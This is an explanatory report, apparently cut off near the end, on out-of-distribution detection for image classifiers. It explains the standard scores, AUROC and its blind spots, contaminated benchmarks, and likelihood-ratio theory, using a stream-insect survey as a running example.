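# Is there a theory for designing anomaly detectors in deep learning?

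## What is a detector of unfamiliar inputs asked to do, and how is it judged?

Anomaly detection means picking out observations that do not fit the usual pattern of the data. Banks use it to detect fraud, factories to find damaged parts, and hospitals to help with diagnosis. Over the past ten years, researchers have developed a version for neural networks, called out-of-distribution detection, which tests whether a new input resembles the network's training data. They have published hundreds of methods, but several researchers complain that no theory explains why the methods work.

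*AI in Open Worlds* (Dietterich, 2024) gives an example from stream ecology. Biologists can judge the health of a stream from the insects living in it, because the mix of species shows which pollutants have been in the water. They collect specimens with a net, photograph them in the lab, and identify them with a classifier, a program that learns from labelled examples to assign each picture to a class. Entomologists gathered 100 specimens from each of 54 taxa (species or groups of related species), and a classifier trained on the pictures was about 90% accurate. But the United States has about 1,200 species of freshwater insect, the world has about 76,000, and the nets also bring up leaves and trash.

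A classifier of this kind has to call a leaf an insect. A modern network first turns the picture into a list of numbers called features, the activations of its last hidden layer. From the features it computes one number per class, the logit ℓₖ, and a function called softmax converts the logits into probabilities:

pₖ = exp(ℓₖ) / [exp(ℓ₁) + … + exp(ℓ_K)]

The K = 54 probabilities always add up to 1, and there is no output for "none of these", so the network gives the leaf the name of whichever insect has the highest probability. The probabilities for a leaf need not be spread evenly, because the exponential turns small differences between logits into large differences between probabilities. In *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) fed random noise to a network that reads handwritten digits, and it assigned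 its chosen digit a probability of 91% on average.

In 2011, Dietterich's group made a simple estimate of how well they could separate new kinds of insect from the 54 known ones. The equal error rate was 20%, meaning that when the system is set so that both error rates match, it rejects a fifth of the known insects and accepts a fifth of the new ones. Dietterich considers the classifier unusable until someone solves this problem.

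### What counts as unfamiliar

An input is in-distribution (ID) if it comes from the same probability distribution as the training data. It is out-of-distribution (OOD) if it comes from some other distribution, which the designer usually does not know when building the detector.

"Anomaly" is the older and looser word. *A Unifying Review of Deep and Shallow Anomaly Detection* (Ruff, Kauffmann and colleagues, 2020) defines an anomaly as any point x where p(x), the probability density of normal data, falls below some small threshold. The review also describes a finer distinction. If cats are the normal data, a dog is an anomaly because a different process produced it, a LaPerm (a rare breed of cat) is an outlier, and a newly bred kind of cat is a novelty. Ruff and colleagues then drop the distinction because the methods are much the same for all three. It matters for the stream survey, though.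 A rare but genuine member of the 54 taxa has low density and should still be given its proper name, while an unknown species may look so much like a known one that its pictures fall where the density is high. So "anomaly" is best kept for an input that a different process produced, whatever its density.

*Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes two ways in which distributions can differ. In a semantic shift, the new inputs belong to classes for which the model has no label, such as a 55th taxon (a novel category). In a covariate shift, the classes stay the same but their appearance changes. Covariate shift is common in insect recognition. For example, the dataset in *Insect Identification in the Wild* (2024) combines pictures from museums and citizen-science platforms with pictures from automatic camera traps in the field, where the same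 species can look quite different.

Whether a detector should flag a covariate shift depends on its use. An ecologist wants a blurry photo of a stonefly classified as a stonefly. Yang and colleagues point out that in medical imaging one may prefer a model that refuses any input unlike its training data, even if the disease is familiar. Most research on OOD detection concerns semantic shift, but a detector's errors are not well defined unless someone states which shifts it should flag.

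In *OpenOOD v1.5*, a large benchmark of detection methods, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2023) say that earlier work lacked a formal definition of OOD, and they give one. Roughly, a distribution is OOD if nearly all of its probability lies where the ID distribution has almost none. Meeting this definition does not guarantee that perfect detection is possible, because the definition applies to pairs of an input and its label, while the detector sees only the input. For example, a new species counts as OOD because its label never occurs in the training data, even if its photographs are indistinguishable from those of a known species.

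Researchers therefore roughly divide OOD inputs into near OOD, which closely resemble the training data, and far OOD, which plainly do not. In the benchmark's first version, *OpenOOD* (2022), near OOD has only a semantic shift, while far OOD also has an obvious change of style. For CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes such as airplanes and trucks, photographs of other objects are near OOD and handwritten digits are far OOD. For ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, Zhang and colleagues could not draw the line by meaning, so they labelled as near the datasets on which existing detectors performed poorly. "Near" on ImageNet therefore partly means "difficult for current methods", so it is a poor explanation of why those methods have difficulty.

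### A score and a threshold

Nearly every detector computes a single number, the score s(x), for each input x and flags the input if the score reaches a threshold λ. In this report, a higher score means a more anomalous input, although many papers use the opposite sign.

Designers usually set the threshold from ID data alone. *Latent space analysis and generalization to out-of-distribution data* (2025) describes the method for one particular score, and it works for other scores too. The designer chooses a tolerable false-alarm rate α, the share of ID inputs that the detector flags. The designer then sorts the scores of n ID inputs in ascending order and uses the one in position n(1 − α) as the threshold. With 1,000 known insects and α = 5%, the threshold is the 950th score. If future insects resemble those 1,000, the detector will flag about 5% of them.

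The detection rate, or power, is the share of OOD inputs that the detector flags. This recipe does not determine it, because it depends on the score and on OOD inputs the designer has not seen. If both distributions were known, the ideal score would be the likelihood ratio, which is the density of x under the OOD distribution divided by its density under the ID distribution. In practice they are not both known, so designers choose among substitutes.

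### The standard scores

The **maximum softmax probability** score is s(x) = −maxₖ pₖ, so an input counts as anomalous when the network's top probability is low. Hendrycks and Gimpel proposed it as a baseline. They knew that softmax probabilities are bad measures of confidence, as the noise experiment shows. But a detector only needs the top probability to be lower for OOD inputs than for correctly classified ones, and they found that it tends to be.

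The **maximum logit** score, s(x) = −maxₖ ℓₖ, uses the largest logit instead of the largest softmax probability. *Scaling Out-of-Distribution Detection for Real-World Settings* (Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues, 2019) introduced it because a network with many similar classes splits its probability among them, so a low top probability may only mean that the exact class is hard to determine.

The **energy** score is E(x) = −log[exp(ℓ₁) + … + exp(ℓ_K)], which combines the logits ℓ₁, …, ℓ_K of all the classes. It is low when at least one logit is large. *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection* (Liu, Owens and colleagues, 2020) gives an example in which a network's top probability is 1.0 for a CIFAR-10 photograph and 0.99 for a picture of a house number. The two images' energies, −11.19 and −7.11, are much easier to tell apart.

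A made-up case shows how these three scores can disagree. Suppose a stonefly gets a logit of 12 for each of two nearly identical species and 0 for the other 52, while a leaf gets 6 for one species and 0 for the other 53. The top probability is 0.50 for the stonefly and 0.88 for the leaf, so the softmax score wrongly ranks the stonefly as more anomalous. The maximum logit (12 against 6) and the energy (−12.7 against −6.1) both correctly rank the leaf as more anomalous. Liu and colleagues show that the logarithm of the top probability equals the energy plus the maximum logit. Familiar inputs tend to have lower energy and a higher maximum logit, so the two signals partly cancel in the softmax score.

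The **Mahalanobis distance** score is computed from the features, z. *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2018) computes the mean μₖ of each class's training features and one covariance matrix C shared by all classes. The score is s(x) = minₖ (z − μₖ)ᵀ C⁻¹ (z − μₖ), the squared distance to the closest class mean, rescaled by C so that a step in a direction where training features vary a lot adds less than an equal step in a direction where they hardly vary. Using this score amounts to assuming that each class's features have a bell-shaped (Gaussian) distribution.

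Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors*, tested that assumption on their networks' features and found that it failed. Their nearest-neighbour score doesn't need it. They scale every feature vector to length 1 and compute s(x) = ‖z − z₍ₖ₎‖, where z is the input's scaled vector and z₍ₖ₎ is that of the k-th closest training example. Using the k-th neighbour (the 50th for CIFAR-10) keeps one stray training image from making an odd input look normal.

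A detector can use **reconstruction error** as its score. An autoencoder is a network that compresses an input x into a short code and then rebuilds it as x̂. The score is s(x) = ‖x − x̂‖, which should be higher for strange inputs if the network was trained only on normal ones. An experimental self-driving van used this idea in the early 1990s, treating its steering angle as suspect if the network could not reconstruct the road image. According to Dietterich, very few people can get deep autoencoders to work this way, because a network with too much capacity learns to compress images in general and rebuilds strange ones well too. *Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes recent versions that corrupt the input with noise and use a diffusion model, the kind of network behind many image generators, to restore it.

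A generative model trained on the normal data can estimate its density p(x), which gives the anomaly score s(x) = −log p(x). This score is the most literal use of Ruff and colleagues' definition. Liu and colleagues call density a natural choice but reject it, citing earlier findings that densities from deep generative models are unreliable for this purpose.

The first three scores need only a trained classifier's outputs. Both distance scores also need the classifier's features for the training set, and the last two scores normally require a separate model.

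### Measuring a detector

Accuracy is misleading when anomalies are rare. If 1% of inputs are anomalous, a detector that never flags anything is 99% accurate. Hendrycks and Gimpel warned about this problem and adopted AUROC instead, which is the area under the ROC curve. The curve plots the detection rate against the false-alarm rate as the threshold moves through all its possible values. AUROC equals the probability that a random OOD input scores as more anomalous than a random ID input, so random scoring gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

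The other common metric is FPR@95, the share of OOD inputs that the detector accepts as ID when the threshold accepts 95% of ID inputs. Lower is better. This definition treats ID as the positive class, as Liu and colleagues and Sun and colleagues do. Zhang and colleagues treat OOD as positive, so in their benchmark FPR@95 is the share of ID inputs flagged as OOD when the detector catches 95% of OOD inputs. FPR@95 values can't be compared across the two conventions, but AUROC is the same under both.

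Here are the AUROCs, in per cent, of five of the scores in experiments by Zhang and colleagues, averaged over several OOD datasets.

| Score | CIFAR-10, near | CIFAR-10, far | ImageNet, near | ImageNet, far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 88.0 | 90.7 | 76.0 | 85.2 |
| Maximum logit | 87.5 | 91.1 | 76.5 | 89.6 |
| Energy | 87.6 | 91.2 | 75.9 | 89.5 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 84.2 | 89.7 | 55.4 | 74.3 |
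| Nearest-neighbour distance | 90.6 | 93.0 | 71.1 | 90.2 |

Every score is worse at detecting near OOD inputs than far ones, and the gap is wide on ImageNet. The ranking of the scores also changes with the dataset. Nearest-neighbour distance is the best of the five on near OOD for CIFAR-10 but the second worst for ImageNet, where the oldest and simplest score beats it by five points. Zhang and colleagues compared about 40 methods and found that none was consistently the best.

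### What AUROC leaves out

A detector with a 90% detection rate and a 5% false-alarm rate would be good, since the best method in Sun and colleagues' CIFAR-10 tests detected 89% of OOD inputs, on average, at the same false-alarm rate. If the detector with a 90% detection rate screens 10,000 inputs, of which 100 (1%) are anomalies, it catches 90 of them and also flags 495 (5%) of the 9,900 normal inputs. Only 90 of the 585 flagged inputs, about 15%, are anomalies.

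In a test with equal numbers of ID and OOD inputs, 95% of the same detector's flags would be right. Only the base rate, the share of anomalies among the inputs, has changed. For half of the flags to be right at a base rate of 1%, with detection still at 90%, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.9%. AUROC does not depend on the base rate, so Hendrycks and Gimpel added a second measure that does, the area under the precision-recall curve. But this measure reflects the base rate in the test set, which depends on how the benchmark's builders put it together.

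AUROC also averages over all thresholds, while a detector in use has only one. Humblot-Renaux, Escalera and Moeslund (2023), in *Beyond AUROC & co. for evaluating out-of-distribution detection performance*, criticise the field for paying so little attention to the threshold, and propose a measure that penalises poor separation between ID and OOD scores. As an extreme example, suppose detector A scores 90% of new species above every known insect and the other 10% below every known insect. Detector B scores all new species above 90% of known insects but below the remaining 10%, which might be damaged specimens. Both have an AUROC of 0.9, but if the threshold is set to allow 5% false alarms, A catches 90% of the new species and B catches none.

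Lu and colleagues list the harm done by mistakes among the practical criteria for anomaly detectors, along with speed and computing needs. In the example with 10,000 inputs, the detector makes 505 mistakes: 10 misses and 495 false alarms. Without a detector, there are 100 misses. If a miss is no worse than a false alarm, using the detector does at least five times as much harm as leaving it out. The detector is worth using only if a miss is more than 5.5 times as harmful as a false alarm. This may well be true in a stream survey, where a false alarm takes an entomologist a minute to check at the microscope. A ranking by AUROC includes none of this information.

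Insect recognition has improved a lot since 2011. *CUBE* (Tan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports a mean AUROC of 98.4% on one part of a benchmark called Open-Insect, with 95.2% accuracy on the known species. Its training includes pictures of additional species from outside the known set, because unknown species are often close to a particular known one and cause confident errors. The result is strong, but it doesn't tell an ecologist how many false alarms to expect before finding a new species. A detector with an AUROC of 98.4% could raise no false alarms and miss only 1.6% of the insects from new species. Another with the same score could catch none of them until it had flagged 1.6% of the known insects. In a batch of 10,000 insects, 100 of them from new species, that would mean 158 false alarms before the first correct one.

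## Why do researchers say these detectors lack a theory?

Researchers have made this complaint for about as long as they have tried to make deep networks reject unfamiliar inputs. In *Towards Open Set Deep Networks* (2015), Bendale and Boult tried rejecting an image when the network's top softmax probability was low. This helped somewhat, but they noted that nothing in the theory or practice of deep networks met the formal definition of open set recognition, the task of identifying known classes while rejecting unknown ones.

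Dietterich later gave a reason to expect such scores to fail. In his conference talk *A Representation Analysis of Image Anomaly Detection* (2021), he pointed out that training rewards a classifier only for telling the known classes apart, so the network should discard everything else in the picture. A network that separates 54 kinds of insect by their gills and legs does not need the information that distinguishes an insect from a leaf. If it discards that information, a leaf and an insect can end up with the same features, and any score computed from those features will be the same for both.

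Yet the maximum softmax probability and the maximum logit work fairly well. Several groups had also noticed that they work better on better classifiers, although a better classifier ought to be more specialised. "We have no theory why," Dietterich wrote. His one suggestion was that very large networks fit their training labels almost perfectly, so the training signal fades to nothing, perhaps before the network has discarded the information it doesn't need for classification. The detectors would then be working by luck. Dietterich calls reconstruction error theoretically sensible, but few people can get it to work.

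The talk also includes an estimate of how much the standard scores miss. Dietterich's student Risheek Garrepalli trained a network on six of the ten CIFAR-10 classes and used the other four as anomalies. Scoring anomalies by the maximum logit gave an AUROC of 0.776. A second program, which used the same features but learned from labelled examples of the anomalies, reached 0.905. A real detector can't be expected to match that, because the labelled examples came from the same four classes as the test anomalies. But the features held information that the maximum logit did not use, and designers have no theory for extracting it without labelled anomalies.

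In an undated talk, *Anomaly Detection in Machine Learning and Computer Vision*, Dietterich says three approaches have a principled justification: looking for a signal in a classifier's features, training on simulated anomalies, and training a network on a task it should fail when the input is anomalous. He calls the many other methods ad hoc.

Marius Kloft, a computer scientist at Kaiserslautern, has led a project since 2021, funded by the German Research Foundation (DFG), to develop the first learning theory of deep anomaly detection. According to the project description, *Theory of Deep Anomaly Detection*, deep learning has effectively solved many complex benchmarks, but theoretical understanding is still mostly limited to older, "shallow" methods.

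The description also explains why the theory is hard to build. Classical learning theory gives a bound on how much worse a model can do on new data than on its training data, provided that both come from the same distribution. Such a bound applies to a detector's false-alarm rate but not to its detection rate, because there is no sample of anomalies. A traditional workaround is to assume that anomalies are spread uniformly over all possible inputs. Modern methods deliberately depart from that assumption and still perform exceptionally well, so the old analysis does not explain their success.

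Other researchers describe the gap differently. In *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety*, Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues (2021) blamed the features, because existing training methods had difficulty finding ones that work for anomalies nobody has seen before. One symptom they mentioned was that detectors for large images still could not reliably flag random noise. In *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, Fang, Li and colleagues (2024) write that very few works study the theory and that this holds the field back. They then prove theorems from which they conclude that no single detector should be expected to work everywhere. So some theory now exists, but a designer still can't use it to explain why one popular score beats another.

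*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) makes the harsher criticism that some scores measure a classifier's uncertainty, and others measure distance in feature space, instead of whether an input is unfamiliar. The stonefly with equal logits for two nearly identical species was familiar, even though the classifier was uncertain about it. The paper also argues that larger models and datasets don't remove the resulting errors.

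Engineers use deep classifiers without a complete theory of them, but they can test a classifier on fresh data from the distribution it will face and get a good estimate of its accuracy. The anomalies a detector will face are unknown, so a test on other anomalies is informative only if there is some reason to think the result will carry over. A theory would have to supply that reason. Without one, designers have to rely on patterns in benchmark results.

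### Forty methods and no winner

Zhang and colleagues found no consistent winner in OpenOOD v1.5. The ranking of one method, ASH, differed greatly between datasets. ASH sets most of an input's activations to zero before computing a score. On ImageNet it had the highest AUROC in the main comparison for both near OOD (78.2%) and far OOD (95.7%). On CIFAR-10 it scored 75.3% for near OOD and 78.5% for far OOD, both about 12 points below the maximum softmax probability.

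A detector's performance depends on the network as well as the dataset. ASH and a related method, ReAct, performed best on ResNet-50, a standard convolutional network, but did much worse on transformers, a newer design. A variant of the Mahalanobis score did much better on transformers than on ResNet-50. Zhang and colleagues had expected transformers to do better overall, because theirs classified ImageNet with about 81% accuracy against 76% for ResNet-50, and accuracy and detection often improve together, the pattern that puzzled Dietterich. They found no clear advantage, so that pattern is not a dependable rule for choosing a network.

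Some of the gains came from methods that were not designed for detection. AugMix, which trains a network on distorted mixtures of each picture, raised the near-OOD AUROC of ASH on ImageNet from 78.2% to 82.2%, the best result in the benchmark. Zhang and colleagues suggest that varied training pictures make a network rely less on features that merely happen to accompany a class. This explanation is plausible, but they proposed it after seeing the result.

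They also think inconsistent testing partly explains the lack of a winner. In several earlier papers, including the one that introduced the Mahalanobis score, researchers tuned their detectors using OOD images from the test itself. In the benchmark's first version, some classes appeared in both the OOD images available for training and those used for testing, which turned detection into ordinary classification. Version 1.5 removes this overlap. The rankings still change from one dataset to the next under these stricter rules, so bad testing can't be the whole explanation.

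### When the test set is wrong

Benchmarks can also mislead because some images labeled OOD are not. Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein (*In or Out?*, 2023) inspected 400 random images from each dataset commonly used to test ImageNet detectors. They looked for objects from ImageNet's 1,000 classes, which should have been absent.

| Test set | Images showing a known class |
|---|---|
| Places | 59.5% |
| Species | 57.0% |
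| SSB-hard | 41.6% |
| Textures | 25.6% |
| OpenImage-O | 4.9% |
| iNaturalist plants | 2.5% |

Some of the categories themselves overlapped. Places contains hayfields, for instance, and "hay" is an ImageNet class. Other images happened to include an object from an ImageNet class, such as the zebra in a picture of the texture "striped".

A perfect detector with a threshold that accepts 95% of ID inputs would accept about 95% of the 59.5% of Places images that are really ID, so its FPR@95 would be about 57% instead of zero. Such mislabelled images also favour weaker models. In one picture of a flying fox, a strong network confidently recognised the oranges in the background, which are a known class, and this was scored as a mistake. A weaker network classified the animal as a squirrel monkey with low confidence, so it rejected the picture and was scored as correct.

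Removing the contaminated images substantially cut the FPR@95 of two detectors, in some cases by more than half. The Mahalanobis score improved more than the maximum softmax probability on all four sets that Bitterwolf and colleagues cleaned, so contamination had also distorted the comparison between methods.

They then built a replacement, NINCO, with 5,879 images in 64 classes, and checked every image by hand. They argue that no program could do this check, because one that could find the hidden known objects would already be the detector the benchmark is meant to test. Many of the eleven methods they tried on NINCO had difficulty consistently beating the maximum softmax probability. Many detectors, especially those that did well on natural photographs, also failed on simple synthetic images like those a broken camera might produce.

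Zhang and colleagues adopted NINCO, but they average it with SSB-hard to get their near-OOD figure for ImageNet. If 41.6% of SSB-hard is actually ID and scores like other ID images, a perfect detector would have an AUROC of 58.4% + 41.6%/2, or about 79%, on that set and would average about 90% over the two. The benchmark's best result, 82.2%, would then be about 8 points below the highest achievable score.

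*Decodable but Not Detectable* (Balachandran, 2026) reports a more recent case, in which a mistake in the training data gave a detector tested on scanned documents an AUROC of 0.326, far worse than chance. The test treated memos as the OOD class, but both the network's training data and the detector's sample of normal data included memos. The detector correctly rated memos as normal, even more so than test documents from the other known classes, but these correct ratings counted as errors. After Balachandran deleted the memos and retrained, the AUROC on the same class rose to 0.911.

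The result drew attention because it was below 0.5. Two standard scores, Mahalanobis and nearest-neighbour distance, got 0.555 and 0.634 on the same faulty test, which could be mistaken for ordinary results on a hard problem. They rose to 0.937 and 0.924 after the correction. Without a theory that predicts roughly how well a score should perform, a researcher is unlikely to notice an error of this size.

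Balachandran devised a check for such leaks and ran it on 24 standard pairs of ID and OOD datasets. It flagged only one pair, and only because that pair was difficult, so the mistake appears to be rare in the usual image benchmarks. The mistake is easiest to make when researchers hold out some classes of a single dataset, but Dietterich (2021), in *Machine Learning Methods for Robust Artificial Intelligence*, considers that kind of test the most realistic. He says that a machine that reads postal codes is unlikely to be given pictures of clothing, but an insect classifier will certainly encounter new kinds of insects.

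### Why a taxonomy is not enough

Some researchers would say that the field is less disorderly than this suggests, because reviews have already organised it. Ruff and colleagues classify shallow and deep detectors together by two properties. The first is the type of model, which may draw a boundary around the normal data, estimate their density, or reconstruct them. The second is how the detector turns inputs into features, using a method that is either fixed in advance or learned. The review also states the concentration assumption, which most methods leave implicit. This is the assumption that most normal data lie in a small region of the space of possible inputs.

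Yang and colleagues instead organise the tasks by which kind of shift counts as anomalous, whether the normal data form one class or several, and whether the system must also name the known classes. The stream survey is a case of open set recognition because it has many known classes, the system must name them, and new species are expected.

These reviews do help with design. Ruff and colleagues point out that a dog may look more like a certain cat, pixel by pixel, than two breeds of cat look like each other. Detecting dogs among cats therefore requires features that capture meaning, while raw pixels may be enough to find a cut in a carpet.

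A designer can't predict how well a method will work from its place in a taxonomy. The Mahalanobis and nearest-neighbour scores are both distances computed from the same features, so any taxonomy would group them closely, yet their AUROCs differ by about 16 points on near OOD for ImageNet. The concentration assumption can't explain the difference because it concerns only the normal data and doesn't specify where the anomalies fall.

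A classification can be predictive. Mendeleev used gaps in his periodic table to predict the properties of undiscovered elements, because an element's position was closely tied to its properties. No such link is known between a detector's place in a classification and its properties. Kloft and Dietterich, who co-wrote the review, evidently did not think it had settled the matter, since both complained about the missing theory the year after it appeared.

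### Four tests for a design methodology

What would be enough? A design methodology should lead from a stated task and stated assumptions to a score and a threshold with a known guarantee. This can be broken down into four tests:

1. Assumptions: the designer can write down what the method assumes about the normal data, the anomalies and the network, in a form that measurements could contradict.
2. Score: the score follows from the assumptions, so different assumptions would lead to a different score.
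3. Threshold: the designer can set the threshold so as to guarantee a false-alarm rate, a detection rate, or both.
4. Failures: the designer can predict, before deployment, which inputs the detector will miss or wrongly flag.

The Mahalanobis score passes more of these tests than most detectors do. It follows from assuming that each class's features are Gaussian, with a covariance matrix shared across classes. The log density of class k is then a constant minus half the squared Mahalanobis distance to that class's mean, so the smallest distance corresponds to the highest class density.

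If the assumption held, it would also provide a threshold. An ID input's squared distance to its own class mean would have a chi-squared distribution, with one degree of freedom per feature. For a network with 512 features, that squared distance would exceed about 566 only 5% of the time. The distance to the nearest mean can't be larger than the distance to the input's own mean, so a threshold of 566 would keep false alarms at or below 5%. But the assumption failed Sun and colleagues' test, so designers don't have this guarantee and instead set the threshold by sorting the scores of known inputs.

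Guaranteeing a detection rate is harder. In *AI Researcher Thomas Dietterich* (Kumar, 2016), Dietterich explains that there may be infinitely many kinds of unknown object, and nobody can collect labelled examples of them all. His group found a method that can guarantee, with high probability, that a detector catches 99% of unknown objects. The method requires an unlabelled sample from the place where the system will work and an estimate of the share of unknown objects in that sample. The estimate must not be too low.

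The biggest weakness of current detectors is that their failures are hard to predict. The Mahalanobis formula implies that the detector will miss any anomaly whose features lie close to a class mean, but an ecologist can't use it to work out which insects those will be. Researchers keep finding failures that nobody had predicted. In *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection*, Anthony, Liang and colleagues (2026) studied artefacts, such as stray marks, in images. They found that artefacts that are hard to detect were usually detected better when their colour was similar to that of the part of the image the classifier relies on, such as a mole in a photograph of skin. One might expect such artefacts to be easier to detect when they look nothing like that part, but most of the 40 methods tested did significantly worse on them.

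## What would the best possible detector compute?

If an ecologist knew the exact distributions of the known insects and of everything else that will turn up in the net, building a detector would be a standard statistics problem with a best solution that has been known since 1933. In practice, nobody knows both distributions exactly. But the solution shows which facts about anomalies a designer needs, and it gives a common way to compare the existing scores.

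Bishop (1994), in *Novelty Detection and Neural Network Validation*, applied this idea to neural networks early on, using a network that monitored oil flow in pipelines. He treated detection as deciding whether an input came from the distribution that produced the training data or from some other distribution. Zhang and Wischik (2022), in *Falsehoods that ML researchers believe about OOD detection*, trace the modern version of the argument to Bishop.

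### The likelihood ratio

Let p(x) be the density of ID inputs, q(x) the density of OOD inputs, and r(x) = q(x)/p(x) their likelihood ratio. By the Neyman-Pearson lemma, a detector that flags exactly the inputs with r(x) ≥ λ, for some threshold λ, has the highest detection rate possible at its false-alarm rate.

Flagging the inputs in a small region around x adds false alarms in proportion to p(x) and catches anomalies in proportion to q(x). If the false alarm rate is limited, the designer catches the most anomalies by flagging the regions where q is largest relative to p first and continuing until the rate reaches the limit.

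The proof is short. Let A be the likelihood-ratio rule and B any other rule. Write a(x) = 1 if A flags x and 0 if it doesn't, and define b(x) in the same way for B. Wherever q(x) ≥ λp(x), a(x) is 1, so a − b can't be negative. Everywhere else a(x) is 0, so a − b can't be positive. The product (a − b)(q − λp) is therefore never negative, and integrating it over all inputs gives

detection rate of A − detection rate of B ≥ λ × (false-alarm rate of A − false-alarm rate of B).

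If B raises no more false alarms than A, the right-hand side is at least zero, so A detects at least as many anomalies as B. Since this holds at every false-alarm rate, the likelihood ratio also has the highest possible AUROC. Any increasing function of the ratio, such as its logarithm, has the same AUROC because it ranks the inputs in the same order.

The lemma leaves λ open, but the base rate and the costs of mistakes determine it. If a share π of inputs are anomalies, the rule with the lowest expected cost flags x when

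r(x) > (cost of a false alarm / cost of a miss) × (1 − π)/π.

At a base rate of 1%, the ratio has to exceed 99 if a miss and a false alarm are equally harmful. If a miss is 20 times as harmful, the ratio has to exceed only 4.95. AUROC doesn't account for the base rate or the relative harms, but here they change only the threshold, not the score.

"Best" has a narrow meaning in this lemma, though. In *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty*, Paplhám, Waegeman and colleagues (2026) point out that the likelihood ratio doesn't depend on the classifier's task. Someone who mainly wants to avoid misclassifications should rank inputs by the classifier's expected error, and someone who wants to know where more training data would help needs another score. When they tested fourteen methods on datasets with several human labels per image, the methods' ranking on OOD detection was largely different from their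 ranking on finding avoidable errors.

### One ID distribution, two opposite detectors

A made-up case shows how much depends on q. Suppose the ecologist measures only body length, in standard deviations from the average known insect, and p is the standard bell curve N(0, 1).

In the first stream, the only new species is two standard deviations longer on average and has the same spread, so q is N(2, 1). Dividing the two densities gives r(x) = exp(2x − 2). This increases with length, so the best score is x, and its AUROC is 0.921. A detector that flags low ID density ranks insects by |x|, because an unusually short insect is as improbable as an unusually long one. It raises false alarms on short insects, which are rarely the new species, and its AUROC is 0.855. At a false-alarm rate of 5%, the best detector flags insects longer than 1.645 and catches 64% of the new species, while the density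 detector catches 52%.

In the second stream, the new species has the same average length as the known insects but half the spread, so q is N(0, 0.5²). Now r(x) = 2 exp(−1.5x²), which is highest at x = 0, so an insect of exactly average length is the most suspicious. Flagging the insects with the lowest ID density first gives an AUROC of 0.295, far worse than guessing. Flagging those with the highest ID density first gives 0.705, and no detector can do better.

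| Score | AUROC, new species longer | AUROC, new species of average length |
|---|---|---|
| Length, x | 0.921 | 0.500 |
| Low ID density, ∣x∣ | 0.855 | 0.295 |
| High ID density, −∣x∣ | 0.145 | 0.705 |

At a false-alarm rate of 5%, the density detector would catch about one in 11,000 of the new insects in the second stream, while the best detector would catch one in 10. The known insects are exactly the same in both streams, so the ecologist could not work out which detector to use from data about them, however much there was.

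Zhang and Wischik use an example like the second stream to argue that low density is a reasonable test for outliers but not for inputs from a different process. The test would never flag a broken sensor that always reports something close to the average.

In the first stream, the ecologist can calculate the whole design. With a base rate of 1% and misses 20 times as harmful as false alarms, the detector should flag insects longer than 1.80. It will flag 3.6% of the known insects and 58% of the new ones, and the ecologist knows in advance that it will miss the shorter new ones. This design passes all four tests for a methodology (assumptions, score, threshold and failures), but only because the example specified q.

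*Probability Density from Latent Diffusion Models for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Järve, Haavel and Kull, 2025) shows that low ID density is the right score exactly when r(x) is a decreasing function of p(x). This is true if OOD inputs are uniform, meaning spread evenly over the whole space, because q is then constant and r is proportional to 1/p. Bishop assumed uniform OOD inputs, but low density can be the best score without that assumption. In the insect example, it would also be the best score against a new species with the same average length but twice the spread.

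However, whether data is uniform depends on how it is measured. For example, if the lengths of insects are spread evenly, their weights are not. Järve and colleagues show that a simple change of scale can even reverse which of two points has the higher density. The likelihood ratio doesn't have this problem, because a change of scale multiplies p and q by the same factor. Järve and colleagues also suggest that some transformation of the data may always make the OOD inputs uniform. Even if this is true, a designer would have to know something about q to find it.

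### No detector beats chance against everything

Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath (2021) prove in *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models* that if q can be any distribution, no detector can be reasonably good for every q, even if it doesn't have to be the best for any of them.

For any score s, we can construct an OOD distribution whose scores are distributed exactly like the ID scores. Drawing an ID input is equivalent to drawing a score t from the distribution of ID scores, then drawing an input from among those with score t. The OOD distribution keeps the first step and changes the second, for example by making some of the inputs with score t rarer and others more common. The detector therefore flags the same share of OOD inputs as of ID inputs at every threshold, so its detection rate equals its false-alarm rate and its AUROC is 0.5.

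The proof assumes only that different inputs sometimes share a score, which gives the second step something to change. Such ties are hard to avoid when a detector reduces thousands of pixel values to one number. The proof holds even if the designer knows p perfectly.

Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath illustrate the result with two measurements, which could be an insect's length and width. In the known insects, both follow the standard bell curve and are independent. In the new species, the deviations from average are the same sizes but always share a sign, so an insect that is longer than average is also wider than average. The new insects are exactly as far from the average as the known ones, so the ID density can't separate them. A detector that flags matching signs would catch every new insect but also flag half of the known ones.

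A detector can do even worse than chance. Any detector will miss every OOD input if the OOD inputs are distributed like the ID inputs it accepts.

These OOD distributions are contrived, and an engineer could reasonably object that they have little to do with leaves. The formal definition in OpenOOD v1.5 excludes them because they overlap with the ID distribution. Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath think it reasonable to assume that common pairs of test sets, such as CIFAR-10 and photographs of house numbers, don't overlap. If they don't, p(x) is zero for every OOD input, and a detector that used the true ID density would be perfect. But they note that nobody can test this assumption, and real density models often fail on these pairs.

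The theorem leaves open the possibility of useful detection, but it shows that any guarantee, and any claim that one score is better than another, must specify a family of OOD distributions. This makes it less surprising that none of the forty methods wins consistently, though it doesn't explain why a particular method wins on a particular dataset.

Naming a family doesn't remove the trade-offs either. Suppose the ecologist thinks the two streams are equally likely and wants the highest average detection rate. The lemma still applies, with q equal to the average of the two OOD densities. At a false-alarm rate of 5%, the best detector is the one for the first stream. It catches 64% of the new insects there but only 0.05% in the second, because flagging long insects catches more anomalies per false alarm than flagging average ones.

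### Which anomalies does each score imply?

If the ratio is always the best score, perhaps every successful detector approximates it for some q. Zhang and Wischik propose to unify the field by asking what stand-in for q would make each existing score a likelihood ratio. They call this stand-in an OOD proxy.

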